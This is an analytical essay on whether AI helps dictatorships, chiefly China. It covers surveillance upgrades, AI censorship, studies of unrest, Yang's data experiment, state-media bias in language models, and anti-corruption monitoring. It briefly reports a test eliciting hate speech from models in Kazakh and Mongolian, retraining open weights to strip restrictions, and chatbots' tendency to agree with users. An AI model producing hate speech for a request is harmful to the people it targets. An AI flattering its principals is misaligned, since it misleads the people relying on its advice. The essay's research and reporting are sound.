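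China is also upgrading its surveillance cameras. Much of the network is about ten years old, and the older equipment could find a person only if the police already had a picture of him. A Financial Times investigation from May 2026, which Antena 3's *Algoritmul care te vede înainte să te miști* describes, found that local governments are buying cameras and software that can interpret a scene. An officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching footage. The systems can also send alerts about crowding, trespassing or people lingering near bridges who may be suicidal. One tender in Sichuan was for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour, with a budget of 900,000 yuan (about $132,000). The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* traces the upgrade to a 2024 directive that followed several violent attacks,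 so suppressing dissent was not the only motive and may not have been the main one.

A demonstration version of a police system for the city of Zhangjiakou shows most clearly how these surveillance tools work together. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) reports that a security researcher found it unprotected on the internet, filled with real people's data. The system recorded the carriage and seat in which someone had arrived by train and collected photographs from the face-recognition gates at ski resorts. It logged where people shopped, how much petrol they used and whether they often went to places where petitioners gather. It also mapped who knew whom, based on how often cameras had recorded them together. It could automatically alert the police when a foreign journalist with a particular tag entered the area.

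All these systems work best on people the police are already interested in. Finding future dissidents among everyone else is harder, and a company called Geedge Networks has been working on it. Geedge sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the system that controls China's internet. More than 100,000 of its documents leaked in September 2025, and Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, found evidence in them of an architecture that combines people's internet traffic with their location. According to Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk*, Geedge's researchers were building behavioural profiles of citizens in early 2024 so that AI could pick out those who might become a political risk. The work seems to have been at the research stage, and American officials think a shortage of advanced chips slowed it.

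Some Chinese officials have used American AI for the same kind of work. HRIC (2026), the newsletter of the group Human Rights in China, summarises a report in which Anthropic said that people linked to Chinese security organs had used its Claude models to target organisers of Tiananmen commemorations. In a related case, operators used Claude to write dossiers on clergy and Tibetan groups that included dates of birth and social media accounts. A human analyst could have written any of these dossiers, but far fewer of them in a day.

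Tenders, police newspapers and demonstrations of the technology show what the police want and have paid for, but they provide little evidence of how often the alarms are right or whether anyone acts on them.

### Censorship by machine and by hand

In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and the chance of living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a man who then sent a colleague a joke about immortality on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The message showed on his computer but vanished from his phone, and his colleague never received it. Another user tried the same phrase with the same result.

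Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, which gives them a strong motive to censor cheaply. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of this censorship, scanning text, images and video and deleting banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built their own systems, which they also sell to smaller firms. Tencent's system also gives users risk scores based on their behaviour, with heavier penalties for repeat offenders, and can monitor workplace chats. When deleting a post would attract attention, platforms can instead push it so far down the feed that few people see it, and its author may conclude that nobody was interested.

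This last method may prevent protest better than arresting people does. The workers in the earlier example need to know roughly how many others are angry. A censor who hides that information doesn't change anyone's opinions or courage, but makes each worker think they are alone.

AI has not replaced human censors. Ryan and colleagues looked at 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers and found companies asking for "political acumen" and a sense of what might become news. The most common salary range was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), which is low for an office job. Reviewers handle satire, coded language and other doubtful cases, and report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct them. This helps automate their own jobs, and Ryan and colleagues expect companies to need fewer reviewers as the technology improves.

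The software is weakest in minority languages, even though the party worries a lot about separatism in the regions where people speak them. In *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez tested several models in 2026 and found that they would still write hate speech when he asked in Kazakh or Mongolian. A new law requires platforms to delete anything that undermines ethnic unity, but Lopez concludes that AI cannot yet fully meet its requirements. The state is funding better models in these languages, so the weakness may be temporary.

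Chinese chatbots are also censored. A national standard requires developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The censorship can be clumsy. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, was using DeepSeek to plan a visit to the Great Wall, and the whole chat, including the ticket prices, disappeared when the conversation touched on Mao Zedong.

### Does it reduce unrest?

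*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure the effect of police AI on unrest. This is difficult because police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might suggest that AI fails to reduce unrest or even increases it.

"AI-tocracy" uses a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. It also examines 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019, of which 28,023 were purchases by police and other security agencies from companies that make facial-recognition AI. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

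The researchers used the weather to separate cause from effect. A thunderstorm can keep people at home in one city while the same grievance brings people onto the streets in another, and the police cannot influence where storms occur. They took 18 daily measurements, such as rain, wind and visibility, from the weather station nearest to each prefecture, an administrative area that usually consists of a city and its surroundings. A statistical procedure then chose the combinations that best predicted unrest, so the researchers could not pick the ones that suited them. The most useful combination was thunder and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, because weather does little to start a protest on a day when nobody anywhere is protesting.

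The researchers found that unrest leads the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases of police AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. When the researchers counted only the unrest that the weather predicted, the increase was between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher just before an episode and jumped in the quarter after it, so police seem mainly to have been reacting to unrest. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

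To test whether the AI worked, they compared how prefectures that had already bought different amounts of police AI responded to weather that usually brings unrest. An extra standard deviation of AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, for example from four extra incidents to about three. Where police had bought AI and cameras together, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone had no effect, presumably because somebody still had to watch the footage.

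Police purchases of AI, unlike the weather, were not random, so a force that bought a lot of it may also have been doing other things to prevent unrest. Beraja and colleagues checked several of these possibilities. AI bought by other parts of local government, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce unrest, so the result does not simply reflect cities being modern and well run. Accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. The same pattern could still have appeared if cities that bought more police AI were also recruiting more informers or settling wage disputes faster. The estimate is also not very precise, and in two of the four main versions it meets only the weaker of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

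Beraja and colleagues also found that after winning a first police contract in a place that had recently seen unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. Such firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, when only about 1% of firms with these contracts exported at all. This is probably because a police contract brings money and access to large amounts of data, which a firm can also use to train products for shops and banks. The party's spending on control seems to have paid for some of the progress in this industry, whereas Huntington's king had to choose between the two. The researchers could not tell whether this spending drew talent away from other kinds of AI.

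These results cover facial recognition in the years before capable language models, and newer systems could be much more effective. They also concern local unrest, and only about a quarter of the episodes were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats. The party can withstand thousands of these episodes a year, so a drop in their number does not show that it is less likely to fall. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI, at least not yet.

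### Ten threats in a million people

The strongest argument that AI will disappoint dictators is that they must choose between two kinds of error, a problem Anastasopoulos and Lian call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that scores people needs a threshold above which it labels someone a threat. If the police set it low, they will harass many innocent people, who may come to hate the government for it. If they set it high, they will miss some of the people they are looking for.

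The dilemma is severe because real threats are rare. Take a city of a million people with ten real threats, and a test that is right 99% of the time about both kinds of people. It will flag all ten threats, or perhaps nine of them. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000 innocent people. In general, if *p* is the share of real threats in the population, *s* the chance that the test flags a threat and *f* the chance that it flags an innocent person, the share of flagged people who are real threats is

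*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a population of about a million people includes ten real threats, and about one in a thousand of the people a test flags is one of them. A police force that visited everyone flagged would make roughly a thousand visits for each threat it found. If it raised the threshold until the test flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, the test would still flag about 1,000 innocent people and might miss four of the ten threats.

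Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic is true of a single test, but the police can run several. Suppose a second system examines the 10,010 or so people the first one flagged, is also right 99% of the time, and makes its mistakes for unrelated reasons. It will clear all but about 100 of the innocent people and keep nearly all the real threats. A third such check would leave about one innocent person.

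Police have always been able to investigate people by hand, but doing so takes a lot of labour. If an officer needs two days per person, checking 10,000 people to find ten would take 20,000 working days, or a year's work for nearly ninety officers. A language model could read the messages and travel records of all 10,000 for very little money, and the cost is still falling. This considerably weakens the objection.

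The second check weakens the objection less if it isn't independent of the first. For example, a man might often travel to Beijing to visit his mother in a hospital near the national petition office. If the first system flags him because of these trips, a second system that uses the same travel data will flag him too. If half of the innocent people on the list have an explanation that is missing from both systems' data, the second check will leave about 5,050 innocent people on the list instead of 100. To remove more of them, the police need different evidence, such as the man's phone calls or a conversation with his neighbours.

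If organisers adapt by leaving their phones at home, every check that relies on phone data will miss them, however many checks there are. Anastasopoulos and Lian think this kind of adaptation will continue for as long as the surveillance does. But leaving their phones at home also makes it harder for organisers to reach people who are not already friends.

The police may also be willing to tolerate false alarms. Pan has argued that Chinese officials accept many of them to avoid missing a real threat, because an official whose district has a serious protest is in much more trouble than one who has bothered some innocent people. In Xinjiang, early versions of a policing platform wrongly classified some people as high-risk, and according to Ryan and colleagues the police had orders to follow it without question. The state interned people on a huge scale there and accepted the errors. In most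 of the country, the usual response to an alert is much milder than internment. If the police only call or visit, 10,000 mistakes may irritate many people without causing a revolt.

A deeper problem is that the arithmetic only works if threats are a fixed group of people whom the police could in principle find. Czechoslovakia's security service had found almost all of such a group by 1989, but this did not help, because most of the people who went on strike that November would not have counted as dissidents a month earlier.

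### Health codes and blank paper

China's Covid controls tested much of this surveillance on a whole population. From 2020, an app gave people a green, yellow or red code based on their supposed risk of infection. A red code could bar someone from trains or public buildings, or confine them to their home, and many people who got one could not find out why they had it or how to appeal.

In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' accounts after a corruption scandal, and depositors planned to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their codes red in a health app. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure, because it showed the whole country that officials could use a health system against anyone who annoyed them. It is also an alarming example of how well such a tool can work. The officials already knew who was angry, so they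 did not need to predict anything or worry about false alarms. They needed only a way to stop those people from travelling, which the app provided. Depositors did protest in Henan that July, and the protest ended in violence.

The larger test came that autumn, when protests spread to cities across China. In October, banners on a bridge in Beijing attacked the surveillance state and called Xi a dictator. In late November, a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. The wider protests began within days. People held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the protests their name and had no words for censors to search for. Law takes this as evidence that censors are slow to respond to new forms of protest.

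Police could not have stopped the White Paper protests by visiting a first organiser, because hardly anyone had organised them. Almost everyone in China had lived under the same Covid restrictions and heard about the same fire in Urumqi, so people in many cities became willing to protest at about the same time. Surveillance can help police stop a protest that depends on one person to set it off, but it is much less useful when thousands of people become willing to protest at once.

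Surveillance was more useful after the protests. Ryan and colleagues report that the authorities traced even protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with the police, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions, while the police detained or put pressure on some of the people who had called for the change. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the reversal as "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens its controls until the public reacts and then abruptly loosens them. They regard it as a sign of weakness, although the party gave up a policy that was already straining the economy, made sure that the protesters knew it could find them, and stayed in power.

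The case is also weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma than it first appears. A lockdown confines everyone in a building, and most of the anger was about the lockdowns themselves rather than an algorithm's mistakes. Pan makes a related point in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, a 2026 interview by the political scientist Rory Truex. She thinks the 2022 backlash happened because the controls had made daily life worse for a large share of the population. She is not sure there will be a backlash if surveillance troubles only a few people and everyone else mainly notices less street crime.

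Today's systems would probably detect a White Paper protest sooner than those of 2022 did, because a camera that can interpret a scene could flag a crowd holding up sheets of paper without being programmed to look for paper. The police would know about every crowd within minutes, but they would still have to decide how to respond to crowds in a dozen cities at once. Iran's cameras also did not keep millions of people off the streets in January 2026.

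### Cat and mouse

Truex began the interview worried that the Chinese government had "invented its way out of the problem of revolution". His other guest, Molly Roberts of the University of California, San Diego, wrote a book on Chinese censorship. She and Pan were less worried than he was.

Roberts accepts that AI surveillance is frightening, partly because governments don't have to recruit and supervise human watchers. But she expects people to learn what the system looks for and avoid it, and the government to respond by watching more closely, which people will find harder to put up with. She also observes that more accurate surveillance may bother fewer innocent people and so cause less of the anger that now limits it, which should worry anyone who takes comfort from the calibration dilemma.

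Pan doubts that any technology favours either side from the start. She pointed out that China already had cameras everywhere and was preventing protests before generative AI existed, so the question is how much more efficient AI makes this. She thinks nobody knows, partly because the models that help officials sort through information also produce far more of it. On a visit to China the year before, she noticed that most women on the street wore sun masks that covered nearly the whole face. She assumed they were protecting their skin, but the masks would also have defeated facial recognition.

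Truex asked whether a government could use what it knows about each person to send them exactly the message that would calm them down. In his essay, Amodei makes a similar prediction about personal AI agents. Roberts said that studies of targeted messages have not found large effects so far, though a message might still matter if it reached a few important people. Pan doubted that the persuasive effects measured in experiments will carry over to ordinary life, where many other things compete for people's attention. Roberts and Pan were both more concerned about what happens if people come to rely on a handful of chatbots for their knowledge of the world. China can block foreign chatbots and censor its own, and most of its citizens will use the ones that remain available.

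Roberts also suggested that AI might help citizens by doing some of the work of the civic groups that the party has largely crushed, such as searching thousands of government documents for evidence of corruption. Pan noted that many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with the skill can retrain a model to remove its political restrictions. Someone in China could use such a model at home to prepare a case against a local official without meeting anyone. It would be less help with a protest, because protesters have to gather in public, where there are surveillance cameras.

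## AI and the information that rulers lack

Police can use surveillance to find out who is planning a protest. A ruler also needs to know what people are angry about and whether his policies are working, but people who fear him are unreliable sources on both.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less truth reaches him. Everyone praises him, so he cannot tell his supporters from his enemies. A ruler who suspects everyone tends to repress more, which makes people even more careful. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a similar spiral. Repression protects the dictator for now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore promotes loyal subordinates over competent ones and becomes more likely to make a disastrous decision.

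Censorship has the same drawback. Rulers want to stop unhappy people from finding one another, but they also want to know how unhappy people are, as the political scientist Henry Farrell explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). Some run secret opinion polls or set up petition offices. China's censors also used to leave many complaints online. In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Stromberg and Wu studied 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Millions of the posts alleged corruption or discussed strikes and protests, which made them useful for monitoring officials. But strikes and protests were also more common where people used Weibo more, so allowing these posts may also have led to more unrest.

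A ruler's ignorance often hurts his subjects more than it hurts him. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state based its share of the grain on those reports. Tens of millions of people starved, but the party stayed in power.

### Planning without prices

In a market, a shortage of boots raises their price, which gives manufacturers a reason to make more. No official needs to know why people want boots. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices reflect knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no planning office could gather. In the Soviet Union, officials set the prices, so a shortage of boots led to queues, and factories kept making whatever the plan required.

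Soviet planners relied on reports from managers, who had reasons to mislead them. A manager who admitted that his factory could produce more would get a higher target the next year, and one who missed his target would lose his bonus. In the 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Uzbekistan took payment for millions of tonnes of cotton that nobody had grown.

Some Soviet scientists thought mathematics could replace market prices. In 1938 a plywood trust asked Leonid Kantorovich how to divide work among its machines, and his solution became linear programming, a method for getting the most output from limited resources. The method also gives each resource a value. If one more hour on a lathe would let a workshop finish three more parts, that hour is worth three parts, regardless of its official price. A computer with accurate figures from every factory could in principle calculate such values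 for a whole country without a market.

In 1959 an army engineer, Anatoly Kitov, proposed that civilian planners should share the military's computers. He lost his post and his party membership. Viktor Glushkov, who ran a cybernetics institute in Kiev, then spent two decades promoting a computer network with a centre in Moscow, about 200 regional centres and 20,000 local terminals. The Politburo rejected the full version in October 1970. Rival agencies had fought over who would control it, and the ministries then built separate systems that often could not exchange data. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Benjamin Peters blames the failure more on these rivalries than on the quality of Soviet technology.

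Kotkin told Patel that such hopes were "technological fantasies", which seemed to allow the party to keep both its monopoly on power and the state-owned economy. The Soviet Union never built Glushkov's network, so its history is weak evidence about what computers could have done for planning. It is better evidence that officials did not want to lose control of their figures. The network would also have carried the same false reports to Moscow, including those of nonexistent cotton, only faster.

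### What AI could tell a ruler

In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued that AI could turn a weakness of dictatorships into a strength. A government that gathered all information in one place used to have more than it could process, but AI systems get better as they receive more data.

Before language models, a clerk might read a hundred petitions in a day. A model could go through every petition and hotline call in a province overnight, sort them by grievance and list the officials who draw the most complaints. It could do the same with online posts and payment records. The payment records might show that families in one city had stopped spending money weeks before any official admitted that factories were closing.

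AI could also check what officials report. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial party chief and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that he did not trust his province's output figures and looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead, according to a leaked cable. The economist Luis Martínez later compared official growth figures around the world with satellite images of lights at night, and estimated that dictatorships overstate their annual growth by about a third. Both men used simple methods. AI could make such comparisons for every county every month, and satellite pictures would have exposed the missing cotton in Uzbekistan.

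AI can give rulers the information they lack only if officials cannot control the data. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) point out in *Spirals of Delusion* that China built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials did not use the system. They punished a doctor who had raised the alarm, and kept telling Beijing that there were no new cases until their annual political meetings were over. Software that read hospital records and pharmacy sales directly might have detected the outbreak, because it would not have needed the officials' cooperation.

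Better information may not make a ruler kinder. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance at different times. Surveillance led to more arrests of political activists and less spending on public goods. A likely reason is that a government that cannot identify its opponents has to keep everyone fairly content. Once it can identify them, it can arrest those few and spend less on everyone else.

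### Yang's experiment

Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression distorts the data AI learns from, because frightened people keep quiet or lie. Harari had assumed that this data would be accurate. Yang called the problem the "digital dictator's dilemma" when he first circulated the paper in 2023.

Yang tested the idea on censorship. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, he took 10 million Chinese social media posts from the start of the Covid pandemic, before companies had to censor certain posts about it, and treated them as a record of what people really thought. He also obtained a Chinese social media company's model for identifying politically sensitive posts. This let him simulate different degrees of self-censorship and measure how well AI trained on the resulting posts could still identify sensitive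 ones.

The AI became less accurate as repression increased. It did worst in a simulated crisis, when a ruler most needs it to work. During the crisis, people stopped censoring themselves and wrote things the AI had rarely or never encountered.

Yang found that adding more posts of the same kind hardly helped. To see why, suppose 1,000 posts out of 100,000 would criticise the government, but fear stops 990 of them from being written. The AI then has ten critical posts to learn from. Collecting ten times as many posts gives it a hundred, but these still come from the 1% of critics who dared to speak, and they may be unusually reckless or vague. The data still lack the plain complaints that ordinary people would make in a crisis.

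Adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users, which the Chinese government could not delete, did raise the AI's accuracy considerably, though it stayed well below what the AI achieved with a full set of honest posts. Yang and Roberts (2023) warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that open societies can in this way supply dictatorships with material for training their censorship tools.

The experiment has three weaknesses. Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor for his online messages in the first days of January 2020, so even the "honest" posts came from people with reason to be careful. The true gap between public and private opinion may therefore be wider than in Yang's data. Yang also used a company's model to classify posts as sensitive, and if he is right, that model should have blind spots too. Finally, a simulated crisis leaves out the human censors, who can add new rules within hours.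 Law thinks censorship will keep needing them, though he suggests a protest could overwhelm them if a weak economy had forced the government to employ fewer.

### Does it apply to language models?

Yang's AI had to learn from examples to recognize a dangerous post, whereas a modern language model has already been trained on a large amount of political criticism from around the world. In 2021, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* warned that such models could learn to identify dissent from only a few examples. Today an official can describe in a paragraph what he wants to find, such as posts blaming national leaders for a flood, and change the paragraph when people start blaming them for something else. This probably removes much of the problem that Yang found in censorship, and his result with Twitter data also suggests this.

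Law notes that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on foreign platforms, so foreign text is only a partial substitute for domestic text. He advises Chinese people abroad to write plainly to avoid teaching the censors new codes.

The censorship of Chinese models might also make them worse at this work. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a model that was never trained on forbidden material may be unable to recognise it, and that a government determined to censor should do so after training. Chinese developers seem to do at least some of their censoring at that stage. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Stanford and Princeton put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five American models. DeepSeek gave inaccurate answers 22% of the time, while no American model exceeded 10%. The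 Chinese models gave censored answers even in English, which suggests that developers intervened deliberately and that gaps in the training text were not the only cause.

If so, much of the forbidden knowledge is still in the model, and the police could use a version without the restrictions. The restrictions are more of a problem for officials who use the public version. Roberts told Truex that when she asked DeepSeek to analyse Chinese legal documents, it refused some requests and got others wrong.

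Language models do less to solve the other half of the dilemma, which is finding out what people think. A model can only recognise complaints that people have dared to write. It may also repeat the government's own propaganda. Yang and six colleagues studied this in a 2026 *Nature* paper, which they summarise in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. In a collection of web text typical of what developers use for training, Chinese state-produced news was 41 times as common as Chinese-language Wikipedia.

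The researchers then trained an openly available model on additional state-coordinated text. When asked in Chinese, the model answered that China was an autocracy before this training and a democracy afterwards. The researchers caution that recently added text has an unusually strong influence, so the experiment exaggerates the effect of ordinary training. But commercial models show a similar pattern. The team asked GPT-5.5 about politics in 38 countries, in English and in each country's main language. The less free a country's media, the more often the answers in its own language were more favorable to its rulers than the English answers. Fortune (2026) reports a similar result from the team's original tests on older models, so the problem has persisted in newer models.

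A ruler who asks such a model whether his people are happy may therefore get an answer influenced by his own state media. This bias should matter less if he gives the model a million real petitions to summarise, because the petitions are evidence from outside state media.

Chatbots may also give rulers a more candid source than Weibo. People ask them about debts, illnesses and quarrels with employers that they would not mention in public, and Chinese companies hold the records of those conversations. But if people learn that the police read their chats, they will censor those as well. Payments and internet searches are also hard to falsify. A family that is short of money, for example, has to spend less whatever it says about the economy. Yang's experiment did not cover chats, payments or searches.

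### Errors that confirm themselves

Farrell and colleagues worry about a different failure, in which AI learns a ruler's mistaken beliefs and then seems to confirm them. Suppose the police believe that one minority is disloyal and arrest many of its members. An AI trained on the arrest records will recommend watching that minority more closely. The police will then find more offences among its members, and the new arrests will seem to prove that the AI was right.

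This has happened with ordinary crime in a democracy. Pluralistic describes a study of Oakland, California, in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave a predictive policing program the city's drug arrests for 2010. The program sent police mainly to a poor, largely Black neighbourhood, although survey data indicated that people used drugs all over the city. When the researchers added the simulated arrests that would follow, the program recommended that neighbourhood even more strongly. Lum and Isaac could expose the error because they had an independent survey and were free to publish. A Chinese researcher who exposed the same flaw in a system for predicting disloyalty would take a serious risk.

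China has already had a damaging experience with a computer model that few people could challenge. Around 1980 Song Jian, a missile scientist, projected that the population would pass four billion within a century if women went on having three children each. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh credits his work with helping to persuade the leadership to adopt the one-child policy. Song's arithmetic was sound, but the birth rate had already roughly halved during the 1970s. From 1985 the government let couples in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, have two children as an experiment, and Yicheng's population grew more slowly than China's. The national policy lasted until the end of 2015.

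Farrell later called the essay's boldest statements "plausibility claims". One of its examples is also less discouraging than it seems. Xi had presented his campaign against rural poverty as a triumph of big data, but some officials met their targets by moving poor villagers into city flats, where they became poor again. Xi found out and questioned the use of uniform targets, so the error was at least partly corrected.

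Language models could help here because they can report things that nobody thought to measure. A system that counts households below the poverty line would record a resettled family as a success, even if the family had no work and could not pay for heating. A language model could identify both problems from the family's petition. It could also set out the case against a policy if asked.

But someone has to ask the AI and then show its answer to the leader. An official who tells Xi that one of his favourite policies has failed runs much the same risk whether a person or a machine wrote the report. The people who build a leader's private AI adviser would also have a strong reason to make it agreeable, and chatbots already tend to agree with their users. Xi could avoid this by questioning an unrestricted model himself, but only if he wanted to hear that he was wrong.

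### Knowing people's minds and running an economy

AI that measures public opinion accurately could still fail to predict a revolt. In Kuran's model, whether people join a protest depends on how many others they expect to join, and that can change within hours. AI might detect growing anger about pensions in Henan in time for Xi to raise them, but it could not reliably predict which rally would turn into an uprising.

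Some of the knowledge needed to run an economy does not exist until people act. For example, nobody knows whether customers will want a new kind of car until someone risks money on making it. This would be a serious obstacle to planning the whole economy with AI, however fast the computers were. But China doesn't need to plan everything, because markets already set most of its prices. Its companies can use AI to design products and run factories, just as American companies do, and the party can tax what they produce.

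Many economic failures also have little to do with missing information. Soviet leaders knew that their economy was performing badly. Economists have told China's leaders for years that households save so much partly because pensions and health insurance are thin. The leaders have been slow to expand these programs because that would mean moving money away from local governments and state companies. AI could describe the problem in more detail, but it would not make that choice easier.

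AI could matter more to the party's survival by removing a reason for political reform. Gorbachev needed public criticism to overcome obstructive officials. A reformer who used AI to check officials' reports and read everyone's complaints could find and dismiss such officials without allowing public criticism, and so without risking what happened to the Soviet Union after 1986. This would not have entirely stopped Gorbachev from allowing criticism, because he also believed in openness for its own sake, but it might satisfy a more practical successor to Xi.

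Kotkin accepts that technology might win the party support for another thirty or forty years, as economic growth did. But he doubts that it can replace reform forever, because he thinks such support is never permanent when citizens cannot vote out a government that fails them. Thirty or forty more years would still be enough to confirm the modest version of the argument.

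## Whether AI can replace soldiers, police and officials

Kotkin's doubts about technology rest on his observation that people carry out the repression. "The repressive apparatus is not a machine. It's not AI," he told Patel. Its members come from the same villages and neighbourhoods as the people they are supposed to arrest. Amodei agrees that dictators depend on such people today, which is why he fears machines that could replace them. Kotkin was describing dictatorships up to now, and he gave no argument that the apparatus must always consist of people.

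The strongest form of the argument about AI and dictatorship depends on whether machines can replace the people who carry out repression, because people can refuse orders and obedient machines would not. Suppose eight people stand between a ruler's order and a crowd, from the defence minister down to the soldier with the rifle, and each has a 95% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the order gets through about two times in three. With two people in the chain, it gets through about nine times in ten. In general, the chance is *p*ⁿ, where *p* is each person's chance of obeying and *n* is the number of people.

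A ruler can replace someone who refuses, as Deng did in Beijing in 1989, which makes him safer than this calculation suggests. But people do not decide independently. An officer who hears that others have refused is more likely to refuse himself, which is how Kotkin's bank run starts.

### Loyalty against competence

In a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier start with a problem that predates AI. A dictator needs capable subordinates, but they are also a danger to him. The general who wins wars, for example, is also the one best placed to lead a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to promote people for loyalty. Hannah Arendt wrote that totalitarian rulers replaced talented people with "crackpots and fools" for this reason. This makes rulers safer from their own staff, but they govern badly and cope poorly with crises.

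Xi's purges of the army are a current example. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (War on the Rocks, 2026) cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the army's key posts have a permanent holder. The essay argues that the purges and the army's enthusiasm for AI both arise because Xi does not fully trust his commanders. He removes the ones he distrusts and hopes that machines can make up for the lost experience.

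The Chinese army's official newspaper repeatedly denies that AI can replace human commanders. According to the essay, the newspaper published 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 with statements that a human commander must make the final decision or bear responsibility for it. The number of these articles grew slightly faster than the newspaper's coverage of AI as a whole. They present an official position, which may differ from what officers privately think, but they are some evidence that the party is not in a hurry to take people out of military command.

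Gunitsky and Schneier think AI offers dictators two ways to avoid choosing between loyal subordinates and competent ones. They can use it to monitor their subordinates more closely, which makes a talented general less of a risk, or to replace them. In a separate academic paper, Gunitsky calls these alignment "via monitoring" and "via substitution". Monitoring is much further along than substitution. Both address what economists call the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone relies on another person whose interests differ from his own and whose work he cannot fully see.

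### Watching the officials

China has tried using AI to monitor its officials. A system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases to find officials who were embezzling money or giving jobs to relatives. Stephen Chen's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (2019) reported that it had helped catch 8,721 officials, although only 30 counties and cities had used it. China had at least 50 million people on the government payroll, so a national version could have caught many more.

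Officials resisted the system, and local governments began to withdraw it in 2019. Gunitsky and Schneier conclude that it probably worked too well for the bureaucrats it monitored. One of the system's researchers, quoted in Futurism's *Did it work too well?*, said the AI could quickly identify a corrupt official but was not very good at explaining how it had done so. Investigators therefore had to build the case themselves, and people always made the final decision.

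Another problem may have been that where a large share of officials take bribes, a system that finds all of them is of limited use to a ruler, because he cannot dismiss them all and still govern. He would do better to store the findings and use them only against officials who defy him. The party already keeps confessions and disciplinary files for later use, and a system like Zero Trust could add to them with very little effort.

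The retreat of 2019 did not last. In January 2025 Xi called for new tools against corruption, and the party's discipline commission endorsed the use of big data. That month, investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, a manager of state-owned assets, after an AI system flagged several public tenders. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that Feng had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe the people judging their bids. A local investigator said his office had too many tenders to check each one. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes a wider campaign whose tools include DeepSeek's models. Local officials will probably find the Zhejiang system harder to remove than Zero Trust, because it covers a narrower field and Xi has publicly backed the effort this time.

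Corruption is easier to find than disloyalty because it leaves traces in bank accounts and property registers. But Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that AI can help rulers find disloyal officials too. Civil servants have often resisted abuses of power by working slowly, leaking documents or declining to cooperate, which was possible because politicians could not see everything they did. AI can now merge and analyse records that different departments used to keep separately. An official who delays every deportation order by a week might once have passed for lazy, but software could now show that he processes everything else on time.

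Monitoring probably works best against small conspiracies, whose members need to find and trust one another before they can act. But the people who run the monitoring can also join a conspiracy. The head of the KGB, who was the natural person to watch Gorbachev's colleagues for signs of a plot, took part in the August 1991 coup attempt against him.

### Seeing is not enforcing

Monitoring also does little for a ruler whose soldiers refuse openly. He may learn of the refusal within seconds, but he needs other soldiers to punish the ones who refused. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) makes this argument about repression in general. AI gives dictators extraordinary powers of surveillance, but they still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. The "last mile" is a term from telephone and delivery networks for the final stretch to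 each customer's door, which is often the most expensive part.

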